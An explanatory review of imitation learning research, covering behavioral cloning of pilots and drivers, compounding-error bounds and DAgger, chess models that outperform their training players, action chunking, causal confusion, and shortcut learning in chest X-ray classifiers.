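Goldberg's study could not have contained a broken leg of this kind, because the psychologists saw only the 11 scores that the models used. The same limit applies to a broader claim by Dawes, who found no study in which clinical judgment beat statistical prediction when both used the same codable information. An expert who can also notice things outside that information has an advantage that these comparisons exclude.

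However, people can also mistake ordinary cases for exceptions to a formula. Dawes describes a veterans' hospital that stopped using Goldberg's formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, although he knew of no clinician who had done better overall. Staff who overrule a formula whenever it looks wrong may correct some of its errors but add more of their own.

### The first behavioral clones

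Behavioral cloning began with skills too fast for anyone to describe. Sammut (1996), in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, explains that researchers asked skilled people to show how they did a task rather than explain it. Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie first demonstrated the method in 1990 with pole balancing, in which a person moves a cart back and forth to keep a pole upright on it.

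*Learning to Fly* (Sammut, Hurst and colleagues, 1992) applied the method to a flight simulator. Three people each flew the same route 30 times. They took off, climbed to 2,000 feet, flew straight, turned right, turned left towards the runway, lined up and landed. The simulator saved the aircraft's state whenever the pilot changed a control (Bain and Sammut, 2001, *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*). The complete record contained about 90,000 of these events.

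The researchers divided each flight into seven stages. For each stage they built four decision trees, one each for the elevators, rollers, thrust and flaps. A decision tree is a series of simple tests that leads to an action. In effect, one take-off tree has the autopilot pull back hard on the stick if the plane is moving and its nose is no more than 4 degrees above the horizon. They built a separate autopilot from each person's flights because the three pilots had different styles. A pilot can hold a steady altitude with either the throttle or the elevators, for example.

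The researchers also had to decide which situation to pair with each action. A pilot takes at least a second to react to something sudden, so they paired each action with the state of the aircraft a short time earlier. But Bain and Sammut point out that pilots usually anticipate where the aircraft is going and prepare a response. Nobody could tell from the log what the pilot had been responding to.

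The autopilots flew more smoothly than the people they copied. Michie's group had already noticed this "clean-up effect" in pole balancing. Human flight logs contain many stray movements from lapses of attention and the corrections that follow. The researchers cut branches from each tree until the plane could no longer fly properly, then kept the smallest version that worked. This seems to have removed the stray movements. As with Goldberg's clinicians, the copy kept the regular parts of the behavior and lost much of the rest.

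In *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones*, Camacho and Brazdil (2001) measured the effect for level left turns in a simulated F-16. On the test flights, the human pilot strayed from the target altitude by an average of 21 feet, and the best clone by 14. The clone's average error in climb rate was 104 feet per minute, compared with the pilot's 194. But another clone, built from the same flights with a different learning algorithm, strayed by 34 feet, so the benefit depended on the algorithm. Both clones also had an input that the 1992 autopilots lacked, the aircraft's distance from its target altitude.

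### Brittleness and missing goals

Sammut reports that early clones, both the flight clones and later ones for a container crane, coped badly with disturbances or a different starting position. Once a pilot in calm air reaches the right height and heading, there is nothing more to do, so the log contains few examples of how to recover. If the aircraft drifts, the clone may reach situations that are not in the log, and its errors can then grow. Arentz later produced more robust clones by adding random disturbances to the simulator while people flew it, which forced them to demonstrate recoveries.

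The clones also had no representation of a goal. A pilot who is too low knows that the aircraft has to climb, and can raise the nose or add power. A clone had only a rule linking a range of instrument readings to a stick movement. The goals came from people, who wrote the flight plan, divided it into stages and programmed the autopilot to switch between them.

The crane experiment makes the clones' lack of understanding look less serious in one respect, because people can evidently also reproduce a skill without knowing what the task is. Six volunteers learned the task from a picture of the crane. Another six saw only instrument readings and, without knowing they were operating a crane, had to bring six numbers to certain values using two unexplained controls. Both groups did equally well. Sammut concludes that a physical picture of the system gave no advantage, as one would expect of a skill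 that works too quickly for conscious reasoning. The comparison doesn't show how the second group would have handled a problem such as a fraying rope.

Researchers then tried to give the clones goals. Stirling asked experts to estimate how strongly each control affected each goal, and generated a controller from their answers. It flew more smoothly and robustly than the clones but needed much more help from the expert, including a more careful statement of each stage's goal. Bain and Sammut learned two sets of rules from the flight logs, one for what the pilot was aiming at and one for what each control did. For take-off, this method needed one recorded flight instead of 30 and produced 65 lines of code instead of 221. It could approach the runway reasonably well but did not yet match the older clones at landing, and Bain and Sammut had not yet confirmed that it was more robust.

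### Chess models that beat their players

When a model learns from many experts, it can also average out the differences between them. Goldberg found that the average of all 29 psychologists' ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical psychologist or the typical model. Modeling that average did not improve the correlation, probably because averaging had already removed most of the random error. But the best single psychologist did better than the group average, with a correlation of 0.39.

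In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked when a model can outperform even the best of the people it imitates, which they call transcendence. They trained language models on the written moves of human chess games from the website Lichess, without showing them a board or giving them the rules. One model learned only from games between players rated up to 1000, another from players rated up to 1300, and a third up to 1500.

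The first two models reached a rating of about 1500 in games against the chess program Stockfish, well above any player in their training data, but only when the researchers set the temperature close to zero. The third did not surpass the players it was trained on. Temperature controls how a model chooses among possible moves. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move with the probability it predicted for that move. Near zero, it almost always picks the most probable move.

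Suppose 100 players face the same position. Each has a 40 percent chance of finding the best move and otherwise makes one of many different mistakes, none with more than a 10 percent chance. A model that copies them perfectly will also find the best move 40 percent of the time at a temperature of 1. At a temperature near zero, it will almost always find the best move, because it picks the players' most common choice, as a vote among them would.

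Majority voting removes only the errors that people do not share. If each player in the example instead has a 60 percent chance of falling for the same tempting blunder, the model will make that blunder every time at a temperature near zero and do worse than all of them.

Zhang and colleagues prove that in their simplified setting, where every expert contributes equally to every situation, a perfect copy at a temperature of 1 cannot beat the best expert, because its expected score is the average of the experts' scores. They also prove that a low temperature can help when there is only one expert, provided that the expert is usually right and errs at random. The cases of Goldberg's clinicians and the pilots are close to this.

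In the chess experiments, lowering the temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average. The gain was much larger in a few positions, which fits the idea that weak players often play sensibly until they make one serious mistake. Zhang and colleagues think the 1500 model didn't outperform the players it imitated because those players' moves varied less. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random errors, but a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in the same way. Moves in common positions did vary less in the higher-rated group's games, which supports this explanation, but comparing three sets of games does not directly test the cause.

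Voting can't be the whole explanation either, because most positions after about the 15th move occur only once in the training data, so there are no other players' moves to count. The model has to treat different positions as similar and combine what players did in them. Zhang and colleagues found signs that the model's internal representations reflected which side was winning, which could help it recognize such similarities. They describe the result as the removal of errors, not as evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

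### Combining what different experts know

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this work to experts who know different things. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, simulated experts who each knew some of them, and trained language models on the experts' output. When 100 experts each knew 20 percent of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest, the model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly. They call this averaging-out of errors "skill denoising".

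Real people often share misconceptions, so a majority vote may pick the wrong answer. A model can still do better than any one expert by relying on different experts for different subjects, which is called skill selection. This works if people write more about what they know. A lawyer, for instance, is more likely than a cryptographer to comment on a point of law. In the experiments, models were almost perfectly accurate even when each expert knew only 1 percent of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they mostly stuck to their own subjects. That last condition can easily fail outside a simulation, since uninformed people may write a great deal about medicine.

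In skill generalization, the model answers a question that none of the experts could. For example, one expert might know who founded a company and another where that person was born, but neither could say where the company's founder was born. Abreu and colleagues tested a larger model on such questions after it had learned nearly all the individual facts. It answered 34 percent correctly, compared with 20 percent for a simple guessing strategy. Expressing the facts in more varied ways raised this to 37 percent. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, such as the founder's name, it answered more than 60 percent correctly.

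So the model often had both facts but failed to combine them. Denoising and selection improve reproduction, because at least some of the experts already give the right answer. Generalization is a limited form of adaptation, and it was much harder even in an artificial world where every fact was a short sentence. Abreu and colleagues note that their account leaves out "skill discovery", which a model would need to revise a practice that all its experts share.

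## How small errors grow when an imitator acts on its own

A model that drives a car affects its own later inputs, unlike one that answers separate questions, because each turn of the wheel changes what the camera shows. If the car drifts towards the edge of the road, the camera may show a view that the expert never recorded, so the model's next decision is more likely to be wrong too. Researchers call this compounding error, and it helps explain why the early flight clones handled small disturbances badly.

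### ALVINN and the missing recoveries

Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1989) describes a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network received a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and a coarse map of obstacles from a laser range finder. Its 45 output units for steering covered directions from sharp left to sharp right. It learned from 1,200 computer-generated road images, each paired with the direction that would bring the van back to the center of the road. On new generated images, it came within two units of the correct direction about 90 percent of the time. It also drove the van along a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus, at half a meter per second in sunny weather.

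Pomerleau hoped to train later versions on real driving, but he foresaw that a network would need examples of returning to the center of the road after a mistake, as well as examples of accurate driving. A good driver stays near the center, so a record of good driving contains few views from the edge and few examples of the steering needed there. The generated pictures had avoided this problem because the program that drew them also varied the van's position.

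In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau explains how he solved the problem for a later version that did learn from a human driver. Software shifted each camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimeters, moving nearby parts of the scene more than distant ones to keep the perspective right. Each of the 14 new images showed roughly what the camera would have seen if the van had been off center. Pomerleau then adjusted the driver's steering direction for each image to account for the displacement.

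The network needed about five minutes of training on a person's driving at 4 miles per hour. It could then drive parts of the road that were not in its training data, at up to the van's top speed of 20 miles per hour. Separate networks learned to drive on a dirt road, a bicycle path and a two-lane highway.

The driver had not demonstrated the recoveries in the shifted images. Pomerleau worked out the right steering himself, so this part of the network's skill came from its developer rather than the expert record. He could do this because moving a van sideways changes the picture and the right steering in simple ways. Nobody could use the same method to work out what a doctor would do after a treatment had gone wrong.

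### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how severe compounding error can become. Suppose a task has T steps, and let ε be the probability that the clone chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert meets. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost of following a policy. If π* is the expert and π̂ the clone, then

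J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The reasoning is easiest to follow for an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation:

1. Until the clone first disagrees with the expert, it has done exactly what the expert would have done. It therefore faces the expert's situations, and its chance of disagreeing is the one measured on the expert's record.
2. The chance that it has disagreed at least once by a given step is no more than the sum of its chances at each step. Over the whole task, that sum is Tε.
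3. After a disagreement, assume the worst, which is that every step costs 1 more than it would have cost the expert.
4. The expected extra cost at any one step is then at most Tε. Adding this up over T steps gives T × Tε, or T²ε.

For T unrelated decisions, the expected number of mistakes would be only Tε. The other factor of T comes from the effect of each mistake on the rest of the task. Some tasks do show this quadratic growth, so nobody can prove a better bound for every task from ε alone. But the bound gives only the maximum damage, and a clone that can recover from its mistakes will do much better.

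### An error rate of one in a thousand

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* gives a simple way to calculate the damage when a clone never recovers. The 2020 paper supposes that the clone has the same error rate at every step until its first error. The probability that this error comes at step t is ε(1−ε)^(t−1), and the clone is then off course for the remaining T−t+1 steps, counting the step with the error. Adding up all the possibilities gives the expected number of steps off course:

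T − (1−ε)(1 − (1−ε)^T)/ε

With ε = 0.001, the clone agrees with the expert 99.9 percent of the time in situations the expert encounters. The table compares this clone with two others that have the same error rate but can recover from mistakes.

| Length of task | Never recovers | Back on course after ten steps | Back on course at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 4.9 steps off course | about 1 | 0.1 |
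| 1,000 steps | 368 steps off course | about 10 | 1 |

For the clone that never recovers, making the task ten times longer multiplies the time off course by about 75. Short trials would also make this clone look safer than it is, because about 90 percent of its 100-step runs contain no error, compared with 37 percent of its 1,000-step runs.

All three clones get the same score on the expert's record, because the score doesn't depend on what happens after an error. A test that started each of them slightly off course would distinguish them. More recordings of smooth performances wouldn't necessarily help the worst clone, since they would contain very few recoveries.

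### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed letting the imitator make its mistakes during training and asking the expert what to do about them. They called the algorithm DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the developers train a first policy on the record by behavioral cloning.
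2. The policy performs the task itself, and the developers record the situations it gets into.
3. The expert gives the action they would have taken in each of those situations.
4. The developers add these pairs to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and keep the policy that does best in validation.

In step 2, the expert can take over for some actions, chosen at random. This helps when early policies are so poor that they mostly visit situations a better policy would never reach.

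DAgger's guarantee replaces the quadratic bound with

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTε′ + a constant

Here ε′ is the lowest average error that any policy available to the learner can achieve on the situations from all the rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the task if the expert takes over right after it. If an expert can always recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong action sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. The guarantee also assumes enough rounds, enough data in each round and a suitable mathematical form for the training penalty. ε′ may be larger than ε, because the policy now has to handle the edge of the road as well as the center.

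Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a track that floats in space. A person demonstrated the steering, and a simple linear controller learned it from small images. With ordinary cloning, more laps from the expert didn't reduce how often the kart fell off, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart never fell off after 15 rounds of training, each one lap long.

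They also tried *Super Mario Bros.*, using a planning program with access to the game's internal state as the expert. The program always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the clone's training data had no examples of what to do right up against one, and the clone often got stuck there. DAgger added such situations to the training data, and the policy learned to get free.

The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where a policy read words letter by letter and used its previous guess to help with the next. The policy identified 83.6 percent of letters correctly with ordinary training and 85.5 percent with DAgger. The previous guess was only a small part of the input, so a wrong one did limited harm.

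DAgger needs an expert throughout training. For the racing game, the expert had to judge the correct steering in up to 20 rounds of the policy's driving. The expert must also know what to do in situations that experts seldom get into, where a person who relies on recognizing familiar patterns may be less reliable. A half-trained policy's mistakes are harmless in a game but could be dangerous on a road. A variant called HG-DAgger, for "human-gated", has a person take over when the policy is failing and records the correction.

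Even so, DAgger can collect expert knowledge that the original record lacks. Drivers know how to get back to the center of the road, but they show this only when the car has left it.

### When a longer task need not be harder to imitate

In 2024, Foster and colleagues revised the theory by studying cloning with the logarithmic penalty from the behavioral cloning formula given earlier, instead of a simple count of disagreements. Under certain conditions, the amount of expert data this method needs doesn't depend on the length of the task.

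Their analysis considers the clone's behavior over a whole run instead of one step at a time. Suppose that a run's total reward always lies between 0 and R, and that the clone departs from the expert at some point in 1 percent of runs. The clone can then lose at most 1 percent of R on average, whether a run has 100 steps or 1,000. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the expected loss is at most about

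R · log|Π| / n

where n is the number of recorded expert runs and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The length of the task does not appear.

This is consistent with the quadratic bound. A clone with an error rate of 0.001 per step would depart from the expert in 63 percent of 1,000-step runs. To depart in only 1 percent of them, it would need an error rate of about 0.00001. Foster and colleagues show that training can reach such low rates without more runs, because a longer run also gives the learner more examples of the same policy. A learner that only minimizes the number of disagreements may not benefit from the extra examples.

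The result depends on several assumptions:

- One of the policies the learner can choose from must match the expert exactly.
- The total reward must stay within a fixed range as the task gets longer. If every step can earn up to 1, then R grows with the task and so does the possible loss, although only in proportion to its length.
- The number of possible policies must not grow with the task. A learner that needs a separate rule for every step loses this advantage, and its loss can again grow quadratically when every step earns a reward.

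Experts who vary their actions are harder to imitate. If each step can earn a reward, quadratic error growth is unavoidable in general for such experts, but cloning can avoid it when mistakes are recoverable.

Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with experts trained by reinforcement learning. After they adjusted rewards for task length, the clones did no worse on longer tasks, and in the game they did slightly better. Small experiments in text generation gave a broadly similar but less clear result.

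They also proved that consulting the expert during training, as DAgger does, cannot improve on this kind of cloning without further assumptions. They still expect consultation to help in practice and think the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain why.

### Exponential growth with continuous actions

Foster and colleagues' result requires the clone to be very likely to choose exactly the same action as the expert. That is possible with chess moves but not feasible with actions on a continuous scale, such as steering angles, which a clone will almost never match to the last decimal place. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) showed in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that this difference can be serious.

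A small deviation can grow by a constant factor at each step. If a deviation of 1 millimeter grew by 5 percent per step, it would be about 13 centimeters after 100 steps and 17 meters after 200. Such exponential growth eventually exceeds any quadratic bound.

An imitator's small errors can grow exponentially in an unstable system, such as a pole balanced on a cart. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that this can also happen in a stable system, where the effect of a small push dies away quickly if nobody reacts to it. They constructed a family of stable systems in which the expert is smooth and predictable and the system stays stable under the expert's control. In these systems, a smooth, predictable clone can have an error in use that is exponentially larger than the best error achievable on the expert's data. Adding the same amount of random noise to the clone's actions in every situation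 doesn't help.

The proof uses two possible systems that the expert data can't distinguish. Each system has its own expert, whose control strategy would destabilize the other system. A clone that did nothing would be safe in both but would not imitate either expert. Any smooth clone that imitates well makes at least one of the systems unstable, so its small errors grow there.

In a simulation of one of these difficult systems, ordinary cloning drifted far off course. More elaborate policies did better, but over time every learned policy did worse than sending no control signals. The system had been designed to be difficult, so the result doesn't mean most robots would behave this way.

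The proof applies to any method that learns only from expert data, including some forms of reinforcement learning, as long as the resulting policy is of this simple kind. It also assumes that the learner doesn't know how the system responds to its actions. If the system may be unstable, no method of any kind can rule out exponential error growth using only ordinary expert data. But when the expert stabilizes the system and the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations, plain behavioral cloning can avoid this growth.

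### Action chunking and noise injection

Robot developers were already using two techniques that can keep errors from growing this way. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explained when each should work.

In action chunking, a policy predicts a sequence of actions and carries out several of them before observing the situation again. The robot can't react in between, but if the system is stable by itself, small deviations shrink during that time. If they shrink by 10 percent per step, for example, only about a third of a deviation remains after ten steps. A clone that reacts at every step may keep responding to the effects of its own errors and make them worse.

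Zhang and colleagues prove that sufficiently long chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially when the system is stable both by itself and under the expert's control. Many robots nearly meet the first condition, because the policy only gives target positions and a separate, fast controller moves the arm towards them.

For systems that need constant control, they recommend noise injection. The developers add small random disturbances to the expert's actions during some demonstrations, so the record shows how the expert responds to being slightly off course. Arentz had done much the same for the flight clones. The guarantee holds only if the expert can recover from such disturbances, but the expert doesn't have to watch the clone or correct it repeatedly.

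In a simulated running task, cloning with enough noise did about as well as more complicated methods that repeatedly consult the expert. In a simulated humanoid task, DAgger, one of those methods, sometimes did worse than noise injection because its partly trained policies performed poorly and collected less useful data. The experts in these tasks were computer policies. Human experts would have to repeat the task while being disturbed, which is reasonable for a pilot in a simulator but not for a surgeon with a patient.

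### Experts who know more than the imitator can see

Most of these results assume that the imitator could in principle copy the expert. An imitator can go wrong because it has seen too few examples, but more data reduces this sampling error. It can also go wrong through misspecification, when no policy available to it matches the expert. More data doesn't solve that problem, so misspecification may account for more of the growth in error once the dataset is large.

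*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) examines misspecification, where no available model exactly matches the source of the data, in models that produce a sequence one piece at a time, as language models do. Even if some available model comes close to the source, ordinary training may find a model whose error is larger by a factor that grows with the length of the sequence. In the worst case, an efficient algorithm is unlikely to do substantially better. The paper leaves open whether access to an expert during training would help.

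Misspecification can arise when the expert has information the imitator lacks. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) studies this with simulated walking robots. Developers often train an expert program that knows the robot's exact state, then train a second policy to copy it using only images. If the images leave some doubt about the robot's state, the copy sometimes has to guess what the expert would do. In the mathematical bound, the resulting losses add up over the steps of the task.

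In these experiments, copying became less competitive with reinforcement learning as the robots' movements became more random. Training the expert with extra randomness in its movements could make it easier to copy, so the expert that performs a task best is not always the best one to imitate. The results apply to tasks where images show most of what the expert knows. Copying can fail altogether when an imitator needs to look for information. An expert that already knows what is around a corner has no reason to look, so the imitator never learns to look.

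In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that human demonstrators have a similar advantage because they remember what they have just done. Most robot policies receive only the latest one or two camera frames. If a person pauses before picking something up, two nearly identical frames don't show how long the pause has lasted, so the policy may keep pausing. It may also line up a part again and again without inserting it.

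This suggests another explanation for action chunking. A policy that commits to several actions at once has fewer chances to lose track of where it is in the task. To test this, Zeng and colleagues wrote a program that could attach a leg to a table in simulation, using only the two frames that the policy would see. Policies that copied this program worked best when they took in new frames after every action. The researchers then added hidden plans, delays and repeated attempts to line up the leg, all of which depended on memory. Policies that copied the new version needed longer chunks to do well, as did policies that copied people. In three other simulated tasks, policies that copied people again needed longer chunks than policies that copied experts without memory.

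On the table task, the researchers also tried to reduce compounding error directly by having the policy carry out actions in chunks. With only 100 demonstrations, even the policy that copied the memoryless program did best with chunks of four actions, so compounding error mattered when data was scarce. The best chunk length changed only slightly between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations.

Three rounds of HG-DAgger, with 40 corrections each, fixed basic failures such as missed insertions but did not stop the robot from endlessly lining up the leg. The corrections came from an expert who was also relying on memory, so they may have reinforced the habit. The procedure took so much manual work that the researchers tested only five of the 15 chunk lengths.

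Giving the policy a longer memory worked better. Zeng and colleagues tested this on two real tasks for a two-armed robot, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a tight bag. Each success rate comes from 20 attempts:

| Task | Frames the policy sees | Success when it looks again after 2 actions | Success when it looks again after 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pill | 2 | 50% | 75% |
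| Single pill | 8 | 90% | 60% |
| Paper slip | 2 | 60% | 80% |
| Paper slip | 8 | 85% | 55% |

The robot did better looking less often when its memory was short, but more often when its memory was longer. Looking often makes sense for a task where it must stop pouring as soon as one pill falls. With 20 attempts per condition, the difference between the best results, such as 90 and 75 percent on the pill task, could be due to chance. The reversal is more convincing because it appears in both tasks and in the simulations. Seeing 12 frames was no better than seeing 8, probably because a longer history takes more data to learn from. Developers had also avoided long histories because a policy can learn the wrong causes from them.

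These tests don't settle how much of chunking's benefit comes from memory and how much from limiting compounding error. Zeng and colleagues compared the two directly on only one simulated task. Zhang and colleagues found that chunking still helped on a different task, hanging up a tool, when the expert had no hidden memory and the policy could see the full state. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this policy may have had too little training data, or that keeping only successful runs may have made the expert's behavior harder to predict from the current state. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) attributes the benefit to both causes and to an averaging effect.

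## Matching expert decisions for the wrong reasons

A clone can also fail because it has learned to rely on a shortcut feature, an input that predicts the expert's decision in the record but was not the expert's reason for it. Such a clone can agree with the expert almost perfectly until conditions change, and sometimes the only change is that the clone is now in control instead of the expert.

### The brake light

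*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a thought experiment about driving. When a driver brakes for a pedestrian, a dashboard light comes on, and the camera records both the road and the dashboard. A policy cloned from these images could learn to brake for pedestrians or to brake when the light is on. In the second case, it would never start braking by itself, because the light stays off until somebody brakes.

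The mistake barely affects the policy's score. Suppose the camera takes ten pictures a second, and the driver brakes once in a minute, for three seconds. The light in each picture shows what the driver was doing a moment earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in only two of the 600 pictures, the one where braking starts and the one where it stops. A policy that follows this rule agrees with the driver 99.7 percent of the time, but it hits the pedestrian because it never starts braking.

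Developers usually test a model on examples they set aside before training. These would not reveal the problem, because they come from the same driver, and the dashboard light follows that driver's foot in them too. The link between the light and the right action breaks only when the policy drives, since the light then depends on what the policy does. Covering the dashboard would remove the shortcut, so a policy with less information could drive better.

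De Haan and colleagues call this causal confusion. They tested it on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games, training identical networks on the same demonstrations. Some of the networks also received the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. All the networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but those given the extra information either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never did. In Pong, the network given the number predicted the expert's moves better but played worse.

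The researchers planted that cue themselves, so the tests show that causal confusion can happen, not how common it is. They also cite a more natural case, in which Dequan Wang and colleagues compared two driving policies in the realistic streets of the video game Grand Theft Auto V, only one of which received the car's recent path. That policy predicted held-out driving better, but it covered about half the distance, averaged 6.5 collisions to the other's 3.4, and needed more than twice as many interventions. The collision counts varied widely, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

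### The copycat problem

In many tasks, a policy can usually predict an expert's next action by repeating the previous one, because people seldom change what they are doing from one moment to the next. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) calls a policy's reliance on the previous action the copycat problem. In the paper's example, a driver waits at a red light and accelerates when it turns green. A policy that repeats the driver's last action is wrong only at the moment the driver accelerates, but if it were driving, it would keep repeating its own last action and never leave the light.

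A policy can often infer the previous action from two successive camera frames, even if it isn't given that action. Wen and colleagues expect the copycat problem when this inference is easy and the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time.

They looked for copying in six simulated robot tasks, using clones that received the last two observations. For each task, they trained a separate network to predict the next action from the nine before it. The clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's in every task, and for a simulated humanoid the prediction error was more than 30 times smaller. The clones whose actions had become most predictable also tended to earn the smallest share of the expert's reward. Six tasks are too few to establish that pattern, but some of the failures looked like copying. A walking robot fell because its knee stayed straight when it should have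 bent, and some simulated cheetahs never started to move.

Removing the history is not always a good solution. A single frame doesn't show how fast the car ahead is moving, and the pill-pouring robot described earlier did best when it could see eight frames. But the frames that supply this information can also reveal the last action.

### Reasons missing from the record

In the brake-light example, the pedestrian is visible in the picture, but an expert may also act on something that the record doesn't contain. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a game with two boxes to explain why this causes trouble. One box contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, but the record shows only which box the expert opened and what was inside.

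A model trained on this record can't tell which box to open, so it picks one at random. It then predicts a prize with certainty, because everyone in the record who opened that box found one. The real chance is one half. In the notation of causal inference:

P(prize | box 1) = 1, but P(prize | do(box 1)) = 1/2

The first expression is the probability of a prize when the expert has chosen box 1. The second is the probability when someone opens box 1 without knowing where the prize is. The expert's choice is evidence about the prize, but the model's own choice is not. Ortega and colleagues call confusing the two "self-delusion."

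The mistake can persist when the model gets feedback. In another example, there are five levers. The best one pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert knows which is best and pulls it 60 percent of the time, and each of the others 10 percent. Suppose an imitator happens to pull lever 3 and gets nothing. Bayes' rule gives these probabilities that lever 3 is the best:

| | Imitator treats its own choice as evidence | Imitator learns only from the payout |
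|---|---|---|
| Before choosing | 20% | 20% |
| After choosing lever 3 | 60% | 20% |
| After lever 3 fails to pay | 33% | 8% |

The first imitator ends up more confident in lever 3 than it was before the lever failed. Ortega and colleagues show three simulated runs of 20 rounds for each method. The imitator that treated its own choices as evidence mostly pulled a wrong lever in two of its three runs, while the one that learned only from payouts found the best lever in all three.

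The same thing could happen with medical records. Suppose doctors prescribe a powerful antibiotic when a patient looks gravely ill, but the chart doesn't record how the patient looks. A model that happened to choose the drug could then treat its own prescription as a sign of grave illness and keep prescribing it.

More records of the same kind would not solve the problem. Ortega and colleagues write that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions," and add that the problem is small when the observations reveal most of what the expert knew. If the chart included a photograph and the patient's vital signs, the model would have less to infer from the prescription.

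One solution is for the expert to say what they would do after each of the model's own choices. DAgger collects similar corrections, but to prepare the model for unfamiliar situations. Here the corrections train the model not to treat its past choices as if an informed expert had made them.

When no expert is available, a statistical method can sometimes help. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) gives the example of airline pricing. Staff setting profit margins know about holidays and local events that the data leaves out. Changes in fuel and other operating costs also affect the final price, but the staff don't know about them when they set the margins. An imitator should try to infer the holidays and events, which were part of the staff's reasoning, and ignore the random effect of costs.

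Shao and colleagues separate the staff's decisions from the effects of cost changes by using older parts of the record to predict current prices. If the effects of a cost change disappear after a known time, data older than that can't be related to today's cost, so any remaining connection to today's price reflects the staff's decisions. The method also requires that costs simply add to the price. It did better than earlier methods in simulations, but it can't fully recover what the staff knew, because the imitator learns only the average decision they would have made given the recorded history.

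### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

A tool that only labels X-rays doesn't affect its own inputs, but the way developers collect the images can create shortcuts. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only about 1 percent of the others.

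The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a random film with pneumonia higher than a random film without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A model trained on films from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new films from both, but only 0.815 on films from Indiana. Its AUC was also lower on Mount Sinai films alone (0.805) and NIH films alone (0.733). Much of its success on the combined set apparently came from telling the two hospitals apart. Ranking every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, without looking for pneumonia, would have given an AUC of 0.861.

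Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital each film came from, and it was right for more than 99.9 percent of the Mount Sinai and NIH films. One clue was the metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right, but the network could identify the hospital from most parts of the image.

To test whether the pneumonia models used this information, the researchers assembled training sets with the same number of films from each hospital and the same overall rate of pneumonia. They changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals:

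| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and the NIH | AUC on new films from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, the models did better on films from the hospitals they were trained on and worse on films from Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana films showed pneumonia, so those scores are imprecise, but the contrast is good evidence that the models were exploiting the difference between hospitals.

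Shortcuts can also exist within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could detect from a portable X-ray whether the patient was on a ward or in the emergency department. The two used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, developers of models to detect the disease on chest X-rays often took nearly all their positive images from one source and their negative images from others. Joseph Janizek, quoted by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), calls this "worst-case confounding", because a model can succeed by recognizing the dataset without learning anything about the disease. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee built a model typical of dozens of published ones and varied it to produce hundreds more, according to Physics World's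 *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Accuracy fell on new datasets. The models were relying on features of how the images had been taken, which can include markers on the film and the patient's position.

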